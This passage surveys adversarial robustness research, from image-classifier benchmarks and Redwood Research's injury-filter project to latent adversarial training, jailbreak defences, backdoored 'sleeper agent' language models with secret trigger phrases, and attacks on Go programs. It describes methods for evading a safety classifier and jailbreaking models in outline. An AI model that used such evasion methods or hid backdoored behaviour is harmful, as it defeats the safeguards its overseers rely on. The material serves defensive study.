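| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The most robust models lose less accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. The ten best on CIFAR-10 average 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best normal model, so they still make about thirteen times as many mistakes.

Developers can recover some of this accuracy by mixing the outputs of a normal classifier and a robust one, as Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) did in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. The method works because the robust classifier tends to be more confident when it is right than when an attack has fooled it. On CIFAR-100, the mixture reached 85.21% ordinary accuracy, ten percentage points above any robust model then listed, and 38.72% robust accuracy.

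### Broken defences and a standard test

Many researchers proposed defences that needed less computation than adversarial training or seemed to work better, but most of these failed when others attacked them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading conference and got past seven of them.

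These defences had looked strong because they interfered with the attacker's search. PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens. Some defences include a step with no gradient, some add randomness that makes the gradient noisy, and some run the network so many times in a row that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed an attack for each.

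Researchers who developed later defences knew about this problem and tested their work with adaptive attacks, but this was often not enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how to circumvent thirteen defences whose developers had tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

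The RobustBench leaderboard was a response to this confusion. Its maintainers noted that the field had more than 3,000 papers but that it was still unclear which approaches worked. The leaderboard tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning for each defence. Two are improved versions of PGD, and one of the others uses no gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

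AutoAttack exposed several weak defences. Four published models on the leaderboard have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, although their ordinary accuracies are around 90%. But a fixed set of attacks can miss failures, as Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion suggests, so RobustBench has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. One model's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with examples made for a related model. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, and Bunzel describes it as the most robust model, but a further attack reduced its score to 73.10%, which puts it second.

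### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows how the best results have changed, using RobustBench's lowest known robust accuracy for each model.

| Year | Main change in method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra pictures without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
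| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the gain came from data. One network design, WideResNet-70-16, scores 57.14% on the leaderboard when trained only on the original pictures, 65.87% with extra pictures, and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic ones. These results fit Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy does, though the training methods also improved between those entries.

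In April 2026 the 2024 model still led the leaderboard, which does not include some newer results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an addition that raised one leading model from 71.3% to 72.9% in the paper's own test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model that uses randomness and no adversarial training. The attack averaged its gradients over 20 random draws, which is the usual way to deal with a randomised defence. The 76.63% is the highest figure so far, but it comes from a different version of AutoAttack, so it is not directly comparable with the leaderboard. Later attacks have also removed much of the apparent robustness of earlier randomised defences.

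### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power alone would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures. They then fitted a curve to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

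where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked pictures. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, which is about 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the data grow. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second about 20 times as many pictures. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much compute.

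The last term is constant, so with unlimited parameters and data, L would be 0.48 and robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. With pictures from the best generator in the study, the constant is about 0.56, and robust accuracy would level off at about 84%.

The curve was useful for choosing training settings. It indicated that the previous record model was too large for the amount of its training data. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same compute on more images, scored about one point higher. Scaling up with these settings produced the 73.71% model, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

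Getting close to the 90% ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations, according to the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues put this at around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. The estimate extends a curve by almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes the same kind of network and training method, so it is a poor guide to what a better method could do. Still, developers are unlikely to reach the ceiling just by spending more on the 2024 method.

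### People also fail on some attacked pictures

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the fitted curve, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best model got wrong. Three members of the research group and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled them. The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

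The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid because the attack had changed them so that the original label no longer fitted. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like a dog. The assumption that small changes preserve the label is therefore false for about 7% of the test set.

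Assuming people would have classified all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling of the fitted curve. The agreement is suggestive, but three people from one research group are a small sample. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and nobody looked for the changes most likely to fool a person.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so bad labels explain some of the model's error but not most of it.

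### The distance from high reliability

Even on the pictures whose labels still fit, the 2024 model fails about one time in five, which is about 200,000 times a failure rate of one in a million. On the full test set, an attacker who can choose which picture to alter would need about four tries on average to cause an error. The only model on the leaderboard with a certificate has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an ordinary accuracy below 45%.

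Results on CIFAR-10 may understate how robust classifiers can be. Its pictures are so small that a change of 8 steps per colour value can redraw an animal's face, while larger photographs contain more evidence of what they show. The human results also indicate that a much better classifier could exist. But classifiers have not yet reached high robust accuracy on larger photographs. The 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7% against changes half as large. ImageNet is a harder task, with 1,000 classes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of picture size.

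### When the attacker makes a different change

All these figures apply to one type of change at one size, and robustness falls quickly as the size grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network design with ten-move adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing would give 10%. Larger changes also make more pictures invalid, so the network's errors on valid pictures explain only part of this decline.

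An attacker can also alter a few pixels a lot, warp the picture or shift its colours. The inner search covers only changes in the set S, so the training gives no direct protection against any of these that fall outside it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes in its review of defences that adversarial training does not transfer across threat models.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, using three different measures of the size of a change. It claims that testing with several measures exposes worst-case failures that a single measure misses. The tests included changes of up to 0.3 of the full colour range, almost ten times the size used on the leaderboard, so some of those failures may come from the size of the changes rather than their type.

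Training against one kind of change can help with related ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made a standard ImageNet network more robust to structural changes but not to colour changes.

A developer could add more types of change to S, but would have to think of them in advance and spend compute searching over each. MultiRobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to nine types of change at 20 strengths, with separate rankings for average and worst-case results. It covers only attacks that alter an existing picture.

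## An attempt to train a filter that never fails

In 2021 and 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI alignment laboratory, used adversarial training to try to stop a story-writing system from ever producing a sentence in which someone gets hurt. This setting was much harder than the image tests because attackers could write any text they liked, and only people could judge whether it described an injury. Christiano had proposed the project. Ziegler and colleagues treated the injuries as a stand-in for the catastrophes that a more powerful system might cause.

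### The task

The team further trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on fan fiction. This generator read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then scored, from 0 to 1, how likely the proposed sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. The system failed if the classifier let through a sentence that introduced an injury.

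The definition of injury covered any new harm to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The team chose this task because ordinary people can recognise injuries and a fairly small model can detect them reasonably well.

The team trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 snippets, each with three sentences from a story and a generated fourth sentence. Labellers marked 10% of the snippets as injurious. Only about 2.4% of the generator's normal output is injurious, so the team used hand-made rules to find more cases. For example, the word "sliced" usually signalled an injury if a word like "sword" was nearby and "bread" was not. Snippets labelled "unsure" counted as injurious in training.

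Early on, the team mistakenly trained the generator on the beginning of an alphabetical archive, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were heavily overrepresented. In his interview with Filan, Ziegler agreed that the tests on ordinary text may therefore have covered only particular kinds of injury.

### Three rounds of attack

The team attacked the classifier in three ways and trained a new version after each round on all the examples collected so far. The team trained every version on the same number of snippets, replacing randomly chosen ones with adversarial examples, so that only the kind of data differed.

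| Round | Source of the examples | Snippets added to training | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote freely and could see the classifier's score | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | GPT-3, a large language model, reworded the manual examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors edited injurious snippets with a word-substitution tool | 4,904 | 62% |

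Contractors could submit a text once the classifier scored it below 0.05, provided they believed it still described an injury. Automatic attacks are difficult on a task like this. GPT-3 could produce thousands of paraphrases that the classifier accepted, but only about a fifth were real failures, and people had to read them all to identify those.

The word-substitution tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score the most. This resembles the gradient-based search on images, except that a person checked at each step that the label still applied. In one recorded attack, a contractor started with a sentence about searching through more than a hundred bodies, which scored 0.67. The score fell as the contractor accepted suggestions, though it rose twice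 after manual edits. After 23 minutes it was 0.002.

The team also tried to train a language model to attack the classifier. They rewarded the model for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. But many of these were harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly blocked, and the model kept writing similar ones. Ziegler told Filan that an attacking model that starts with the same knowledge as the classifier should not reliably beat it, because training could have given the classifier that knowledge too. Filan objected that such an attacker could still steer human labellers towards the most informative examples, and Ziegler agreed that this might help.

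### A very strict threshold

A classifier normally blocks an item if its score is above 0.5. Ziegler and colleagues looked for the lowest threshold that did not make the stories noticeably worse. Raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and if they preferred the filtered ones 50% of the time, the two were equally good. The team accepted a threshold only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate was above 48%.

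The resulting thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the system discarded any sentence scoring above roughly 0.2%. Depending on the version, the classifier blocked 24.5% to 27.8% of harmless snippets. Raters still preferred the filtered sentences in 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons.

On ordinary text, the strict threshold produced nearly all of the reliability. Before the three rounds of attack, it had already lowered the share of injurious sentences from 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%, about an 800-fold reduction.

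### Results on ordinary text

To compare the four versions, labellers judged 100,033 new snippets and found 2,447 injuries.

| Version of the classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 sentences let through |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3.0 |
| With manual examples | 3 | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 3.4 |
| With tool-assisted examples added | 2 | 2.2 |

In the last column, the team gave more weight to snippets from stories where most continuations lead to an injury. In use, the system has to draw many continuations of such a story before one passes, and each draw gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

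There were so few misses that the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, from 0 to 7.0 failures per 100,000 for the first version and from 0 to 5.6 for the last. Adversarial training therefore had no measurable effect on the failure rate on ordinary text.

At this level of reliability, uncertainty about the labels is as large a problem as the classifier's errors. Two people labelled each snippet, and they disagreed on 391 of them, nearly 200 times the number that the final version of the classifier missed. The four versions missed only four different snippets in total, and the researchers considered just one of these clearly injurious. In another, a character tells a man that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he had been hurt, ill or drunk. Both of the final version's misses were ambiguous or indirect. Errors by the labellers could also hide failures,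 because an injury that both the labellers and the classifier overlooked would not count as a miss.

### Results under attack

Attackers took about twice as long to find a failure in the final version. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it, although the 44-minute figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes).

The final version blocked most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Most of the attacks that worked on the final version also worked on earlier ones, so training had fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

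The remaining failures also seemed milder. A researcher rated the severity of ten texts that got past each version of the filter, without knowing which texts went with which version. The worst text that got past the first version mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst that got past the final version only implied that a character's father had died earlier. This is weak evidence because it comes from one rater and forty texts.

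Doubling the time is a small gain for a system that is supposed never to fail. If every further campaign of this size doubled it again, it would take about twelve more campaigns before an attacker with the tool needed a full working year to find one failure. Later doublings could be harder than the first.

### The reassessment of September 2022

Ziegler, writing as dmz, gave a much more critical account a few months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text in which someone was injured. This would have been the first demonstration of such high reliability in avoiding a kind of catastrophe that is hard to define formally. Ziegler wrote that the project "fell well short" of this aim, and he regretted the positive tone of the original announcement.

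He reported that Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, had used the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a score of 0.10%, low enough to pass. Thomas found it in about 40 minutes, and the paper contains a similar passage that took a researcher about an hour. The deaths in both passages were obvious, whereas most of the contractors' examples had been subtle.

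The classifier also had not learned to fit its own adversarial examples. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it classed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted texts as harmless, although labellers had judged most texts of this kind injurious. Yet at the strict threshold of 0.002, it blocked most of the attacks on earlier versions. Training may have raised the scores of such texts from just below 0.002 to somewhat above it, which would reconcile these findings. The classifier would then have become more robust to those attacks without learning to recognise the injuries in them. Ziegler attributed the poor fit to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

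He did not think the project had demonstrated a negative result either, because poor choices in the training process could explain the failures. He thought it showed that a team that makes many mistakes will not easily achieve robustness in a difficult setting, and that it gave little evidence about what better execution could achieve. This seems fair for an experiment with one task and one size of classifier, but it also means that the project cannot support the claim that adversarial training would work if done properly.

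### Four explanations

The reassessment offers four explanations, none of which the team tested by running the experiment again.

**Borderline examples.** The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors chose injuries that were easy to miss. In a typical example, a character's casual remark implies that someone's throat was cut the day before. Training on hints like this gave the classifier little practice with blatant injuries, so Ziegler thought the team should have rewarded contractors for the most blatant failures they could find. The evidence fits this explanation well, since researchers who looked for blatant failures did find them. It remains unknown whether training on those failures would have eliminated them or only led attackers to find others.

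The team updated the classifier too rarely, only once during the tool-assisted round. Many contractors found a simple tactic that worked and used it repeatedly, so a large number of examples covered only a small part of the space of attacks. In adversarial training on images, PGD attacks the current weights at every step. People who need 13 minutes to find each failure cannot work at that pace, but the team could have collected many small batches and retrained after each one.

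Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the attacks. Texts that contractors had edited word by word were often full of odd phrases. A classifier can block more of these texts by scoring anything with odd phrasing higher, without getting better at detecting injuries in normal prose. The unchanged failure rate on ordinary text and the poor fit at a threshold of 0.5 are both consistent with this.

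Training also roughly doubled the time contractors needed to write a successful attack by hand, without the tool. This isn't evidence of broader robustness, because the final version had trained on hand-written attacks too. Ziegler thought more rounds could have solved the problem. Once the classifier blocked everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have had to write failures that looked like ordinary text, and training on those could have reduced failures everywhere.

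The classifier could fail because it did not understand that a passage described an injury. Christiano calls this a benign failure, and even a model with exactly the right goal would sometimes fail this way. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that improvement would teach researchers little about malign failures.

Ziegler would have preferred a task in which causing a catastrophe takes skill. One option was to count only vividly described injuries and train the generator not to write them. A model would then almost never cause a catastrophe unless it knew enough about injuries to describe them vividly, and a model with that knowledge should also be able to learn not to. He told Filan that the team should also have trained the classifier on a broad definition of injury and tested it on a narrower one, to leave a margin of safety. The project used the same broad definition for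 both, so every missed hint of injury counted as a catastrophe.

These changes would make the failures in this task more like the ones that alignment researchers fear most. They would also make the task easier, and they would not help in settings where the danger is incompetence, such as when a vision system fails to recognise a pedestrian.

### Whether a larger model would have succeeded

Readers of the reassessment suggested that a larger model might not make these mistakes if it could reason before answering. One of them, Quintin Pope, gave the passage about the exploding eyes to GPT-3. The model missed the injury when he asked for a direct answer, but reliably found it in the right place when he told it to go through the text step by step. Slightly different wording of that instruction often produced confused reasoning.

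Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had searched for a passage that would fool Redwood's classifier, not one that would fool GPT-3. He said the proper test would be to attack the new model with the same tools and see how long it took to find a failure. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also been wrong until it reasoned, so reasoning had corrected a real error. He was right, but one corrected error does not show how well the model would do against people searching for its own weaknesses.

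Reasoning also makes a strict threshold harder to set. Redwood's classifier gave a continuous score, whereas a model that reasons and then answers yes or no does not. Pope suggested running the model several times and blocking the text if enough answers were yes. Matching a threshold of 0.002 this way would take about 500 runs per sentence. Sam Marks, another reader, proposed training a classifier on the passage together with the model's reasoning, which would restore a continuous score.

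Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better, but not qualitatively differently, because even the best models of 2022 misunderstood many things that people understand. That assumption is no longer safe for current models, and attacks on the modern classifiers that guard chatbots test it better than GPT-3 did. Redwood turned to simpler tasks in which a program can recognise a failure, rather than a larger version of this one, partly because the changes Ziegler wanted would have meant starting again.

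### Describing a bad input instead of producing it

Even an excellent attacker cannot produce every dangerous input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an example from Christiano involving RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors are unknown. Suppose that a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can check them with one multiplication, but an attacker would have to factor RSA-2048 to write the input, and nobody has managed to factor it. If someone published the factors years later, the model could encounter them in deployment and fail.

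Christiano's solution was to relax the attacker's task. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a situation, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a description is called a pseudo-input. An overseer estimates how the model would behave in that situation, and training penalises the model if the behaviour would be unacceptable. Christiano set two conditions:

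1. It must still be easy for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
2. If the model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

The first condition excludes descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone". No model could pass a test based on that description, because it already assumes the failure.

Hubinger proposed to replace this restriction with a weighting. For a description α, the risk is

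P(α is true of an input in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α).

Descriptions that no real input is likely to match then have almost no effect on training, so the adversary can propose anything.

The second factor is difficult to estimate. The overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can produce, so it has to predict the behaviour from the model's internal workings. This would require transparency tools that work even on a model that is trying to deceive them. Hubinger's overseer is also built from the model being trained, with people helping at least at first, so if the model becomes misaligned, its oversight may fail at the same time. He suggested using an older version of the model that the developers still trust, but this works only if they can detect the problem before it spreads to the overseer. The proposal is a research agenda, and Hubinger presented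 these points as conditions it would have to meet.

### Changing a model's internal state

Latent adversarial training is a simpler form of the same idea, and researchers have tested it on real models. The adversary changes the network's latent state, which is the set of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. With the RSA-2048 model, the adversary would only have to find the internal signal that indicates the factors are present and turn it on, so it would not need the factors themselves.

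Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f, which turns an input x into a latent state, and a later part g, which turns that state into an output. The goal of training is

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with the size of δ at most ε.

This is the formula for adversarial training on images, except that the change δ applies to the latent state f(x) instead of the input. PGD can again search for the worst δ. Searching over latent states is a practical advantage for language models because latent states are continuous, whereas words are discrete and a gradient cannot move one word slightly towards another.

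According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), latent adversarial training could activate hidden failures without an example of an input that triggers them. Many latent states do not correspond to any real input, so in principle the adversary can search a wider space than an attacker could reach. A model that behaved well in every latent state an input could cause would be safe on all inputs.

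However, the training falls short of that because it covers only states within a distance ε of those the training examples produce, and PGD may miss the worst of these states. Casper and colleagues also found ε hard to interpret and to choose in a principled way.

The researchers tested the method on failures that were absent from the adversarial training. They first implanted backdoors, hidden responses to particular triggers, by adding corrupted examples to the training data. They then trained the models further on clean data, using either latent or ordinary adversarial training, and measured how well each method combined accuracy on normal data with robustness.

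One experiment used Redwood's injury data and the same type of classifier. Latent training improved the combination of normal accuracy and robustness to Redwood's human-written attacks by only 1.1% more than adversarial training that perturbs the numerical codes of the words. For the backdoors, the difference was 1.0%. The measure averages over all thresholds, so it is weak evidence of performance at the very strict ones Redwood needed.

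The advantage was much larger in some image tests. On ImageNet, latent training gave a 68% greater improvement against 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack, and also against backdoors triggered by a small patch. For backdoors triggered by a natural feature, the advantage was 1.5%.

### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a more specific goal. Casper and colleagues' adversary only makes the desired answer y less likely. In the targeted version, the adversary looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer ỹ most likely:

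min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

The model then learns to give the harmless answer despite the change. The researchers changed four evenly spaced layers of the network at once.

They used this method to defend language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The table shows how often different attacks succeeded against Llama3-8B-instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters.

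| Attack | Original model | After refusal training | After refusal training with adversarial and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another language model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automatic search for a trigger text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automatic search for a trigger text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
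| Many examples in the prompt, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The last column combines latent training with adversarial training on the numerical codes of the words, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The real attack success rates may be lower than those in the table, because an automatic judge scored the attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successes had failed.

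On an older model, the method also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a defence that trains on automatically generated text attacks, and it was about as robust or better on most measures. But attack success rates of 3% and 7% are far from high reliability, and the researchers also found working jailbreaks by hand.

### Removing a failure or hiding it

If attackers take longer to find a failure after training, failures may have become rarer, or only harder for those attackers to find. Redwood's classifier may have learned the style of the attacks, and a model with a backdoor can behave perfectly on every training example that lacks the trigger. In both cases, training can improve test results without removing the underlying failure.

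Adversarial training can even make the failure worse. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others on a "sleeper agent", a model designed to behave harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could strengthen this backdoor. Casper and colleagues found that, under some settings, adversarial training, latent training and even random changes to the latent state further entrenched backdoors implanted in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Latent training removed the same backdoors better than adversarial training on one data set and worse on another.

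Targeted latent training did better. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to five language models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. The basic version of the training did not use these phrases. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows the average scores for two of the five models.

| Secret phrase | Original model, with phrase | Ordinary training, with phrase | Latent training, with phrase | Latent training, without phrase |
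|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

Latent training removed most of the phrase's effect in the first model, but the phrase still had a large effect in the second. In a third model, ordinary training had made the backdoor stronger.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper agent problem, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion. The adversary had examples of the general kind of harm that the backdoor caused, and a developer who does not know what a model might be hiding would not have these. The experiments also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, rather than the sleeper agents themselves.

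Another of their experiments tested more directly whether training removes an ability or hides it. They trained models to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the forgotten material. Two examples contain far too little information to teach a whole subject, so any broad recovery must come from knowledge that was still in the model. The models regained on average 74.7% of their lost performance without latent training and 59.9% with it. Even with latent training, then, more than half of the lost performance was still easy to recover.

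## Whether more capable models become more robust

Many AI safety researchers have hoped that adversarial failures will disappear once models become capable enough. Redwood's classifier, for example, would probably have missed fewer injuries if it had understood stories better. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, argues against counting on this. FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would. To count as a solution, a method only had to leave attackers with no practical way to cause a catastrophe, even if they could still cause limited or temporary losses.

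### How fast the cost of attack grows

A more capable model usually takes more computation to build and run, so showing that it is harder to attack is not enough. In the long run, the computation needed to find a failure must grow faster than the computation used for defence. Suppose a defender uses an amount of computation D, and an attacker then needs an amount A to succeed at some fixed rate. If A is proportional to Dˢ, doubling D multiplies A by 2ˢ.

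With s = 2, spending a hundred times more on defence makes attacks 10,000 times as expensive, so a rich enough defender can make them unaffordable for any attacker. With s = 0.5, the same increase makes attacks only ten times as expensive, so an attacker whose budget also grows a hundredfold can afford ten times as many. Cryptography does far better than either, because each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the user.

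Like robust accuracy, measured values of A are upper limits, because a cheaper attack may exist.

### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

The board game Go should favour the defender. The rules define failure exactly, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any person. They also learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training.

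Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The attackers could run the network on any position but could not read its weights. They trained an opposing program as follows:

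1. The opponent plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first opponent trained this way won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained a second opponent, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. The second opponent won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Its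 training used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute.

This opponent loses to amateur Go players. It wins only by exploiting a particular weakness, which several other superhuman Go programs share. Human experts learned the ring strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat such programs consistently.

### Three defences for Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the blind spot could be repaired. They trained new attackers against each defended program, and every defence failed.

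KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence. From December 2022, at most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's practice games started from positions that showed the ring attack. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, and it won again with slightly different rings. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

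The second defence was an arms race in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the updated KataGo, for nine rounds. In each defence phase, 18% of the games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained against, but it kept losing to new ones. It also became a weaker player, losing 66% of games to the version from before the arms race.

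For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that most Go programs use. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The new program reached the level of top human players, but the ring attack still worked. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter a strategy it would not use.

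The table shows the results. The attacker's compute includes the training of any earlier attacker that it started from.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
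| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

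The 467% in the last row is high because the vision transformer had relatively little training and its attacker started from the original attacker, which had already used about four times as much compute as that training. Adapting the attacker took less compute than training the vision transformer, so the figure does not mean that this program was hard to attack.

A program wins half its games against an equally good copy. An attacker can therefore win 50% of games with no more than the program's own training compute, so the best possible ratio for a defender is 1. Most of the ratios in the table are far below that.

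Training on known positions did not increase the compute needed to attack KataGo. Between December 2023 and May 2024, KataGo received about 8,000 more GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), most of it ordinary self-play. The attacker that beat the May version used less total compute than the one that beat the December version, and it won more often. Adapting it from an existing attacker took only about 300 GPU-days.

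The arms race did better. It increased the total compute behind KataGo by about 30%, while the compute needed for the best attack found at 4,096 positions more than tripled. That attack's win rate fell from 97% to 59%, which still left the defended program far from reliable. A new attacker that had not taken part in the arms race won only 4% of games at that level of search before it stopped improving. By this measure, the compute needed for attack grew faster than the compute needed for defence, although a better attack method might remove the advantage.

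Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. So a defender can fix a known weakness with relatively little compute, but finding every weakness takes much more. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, such as latent adversarial training, or letting a program keep learning while attackers probe it.

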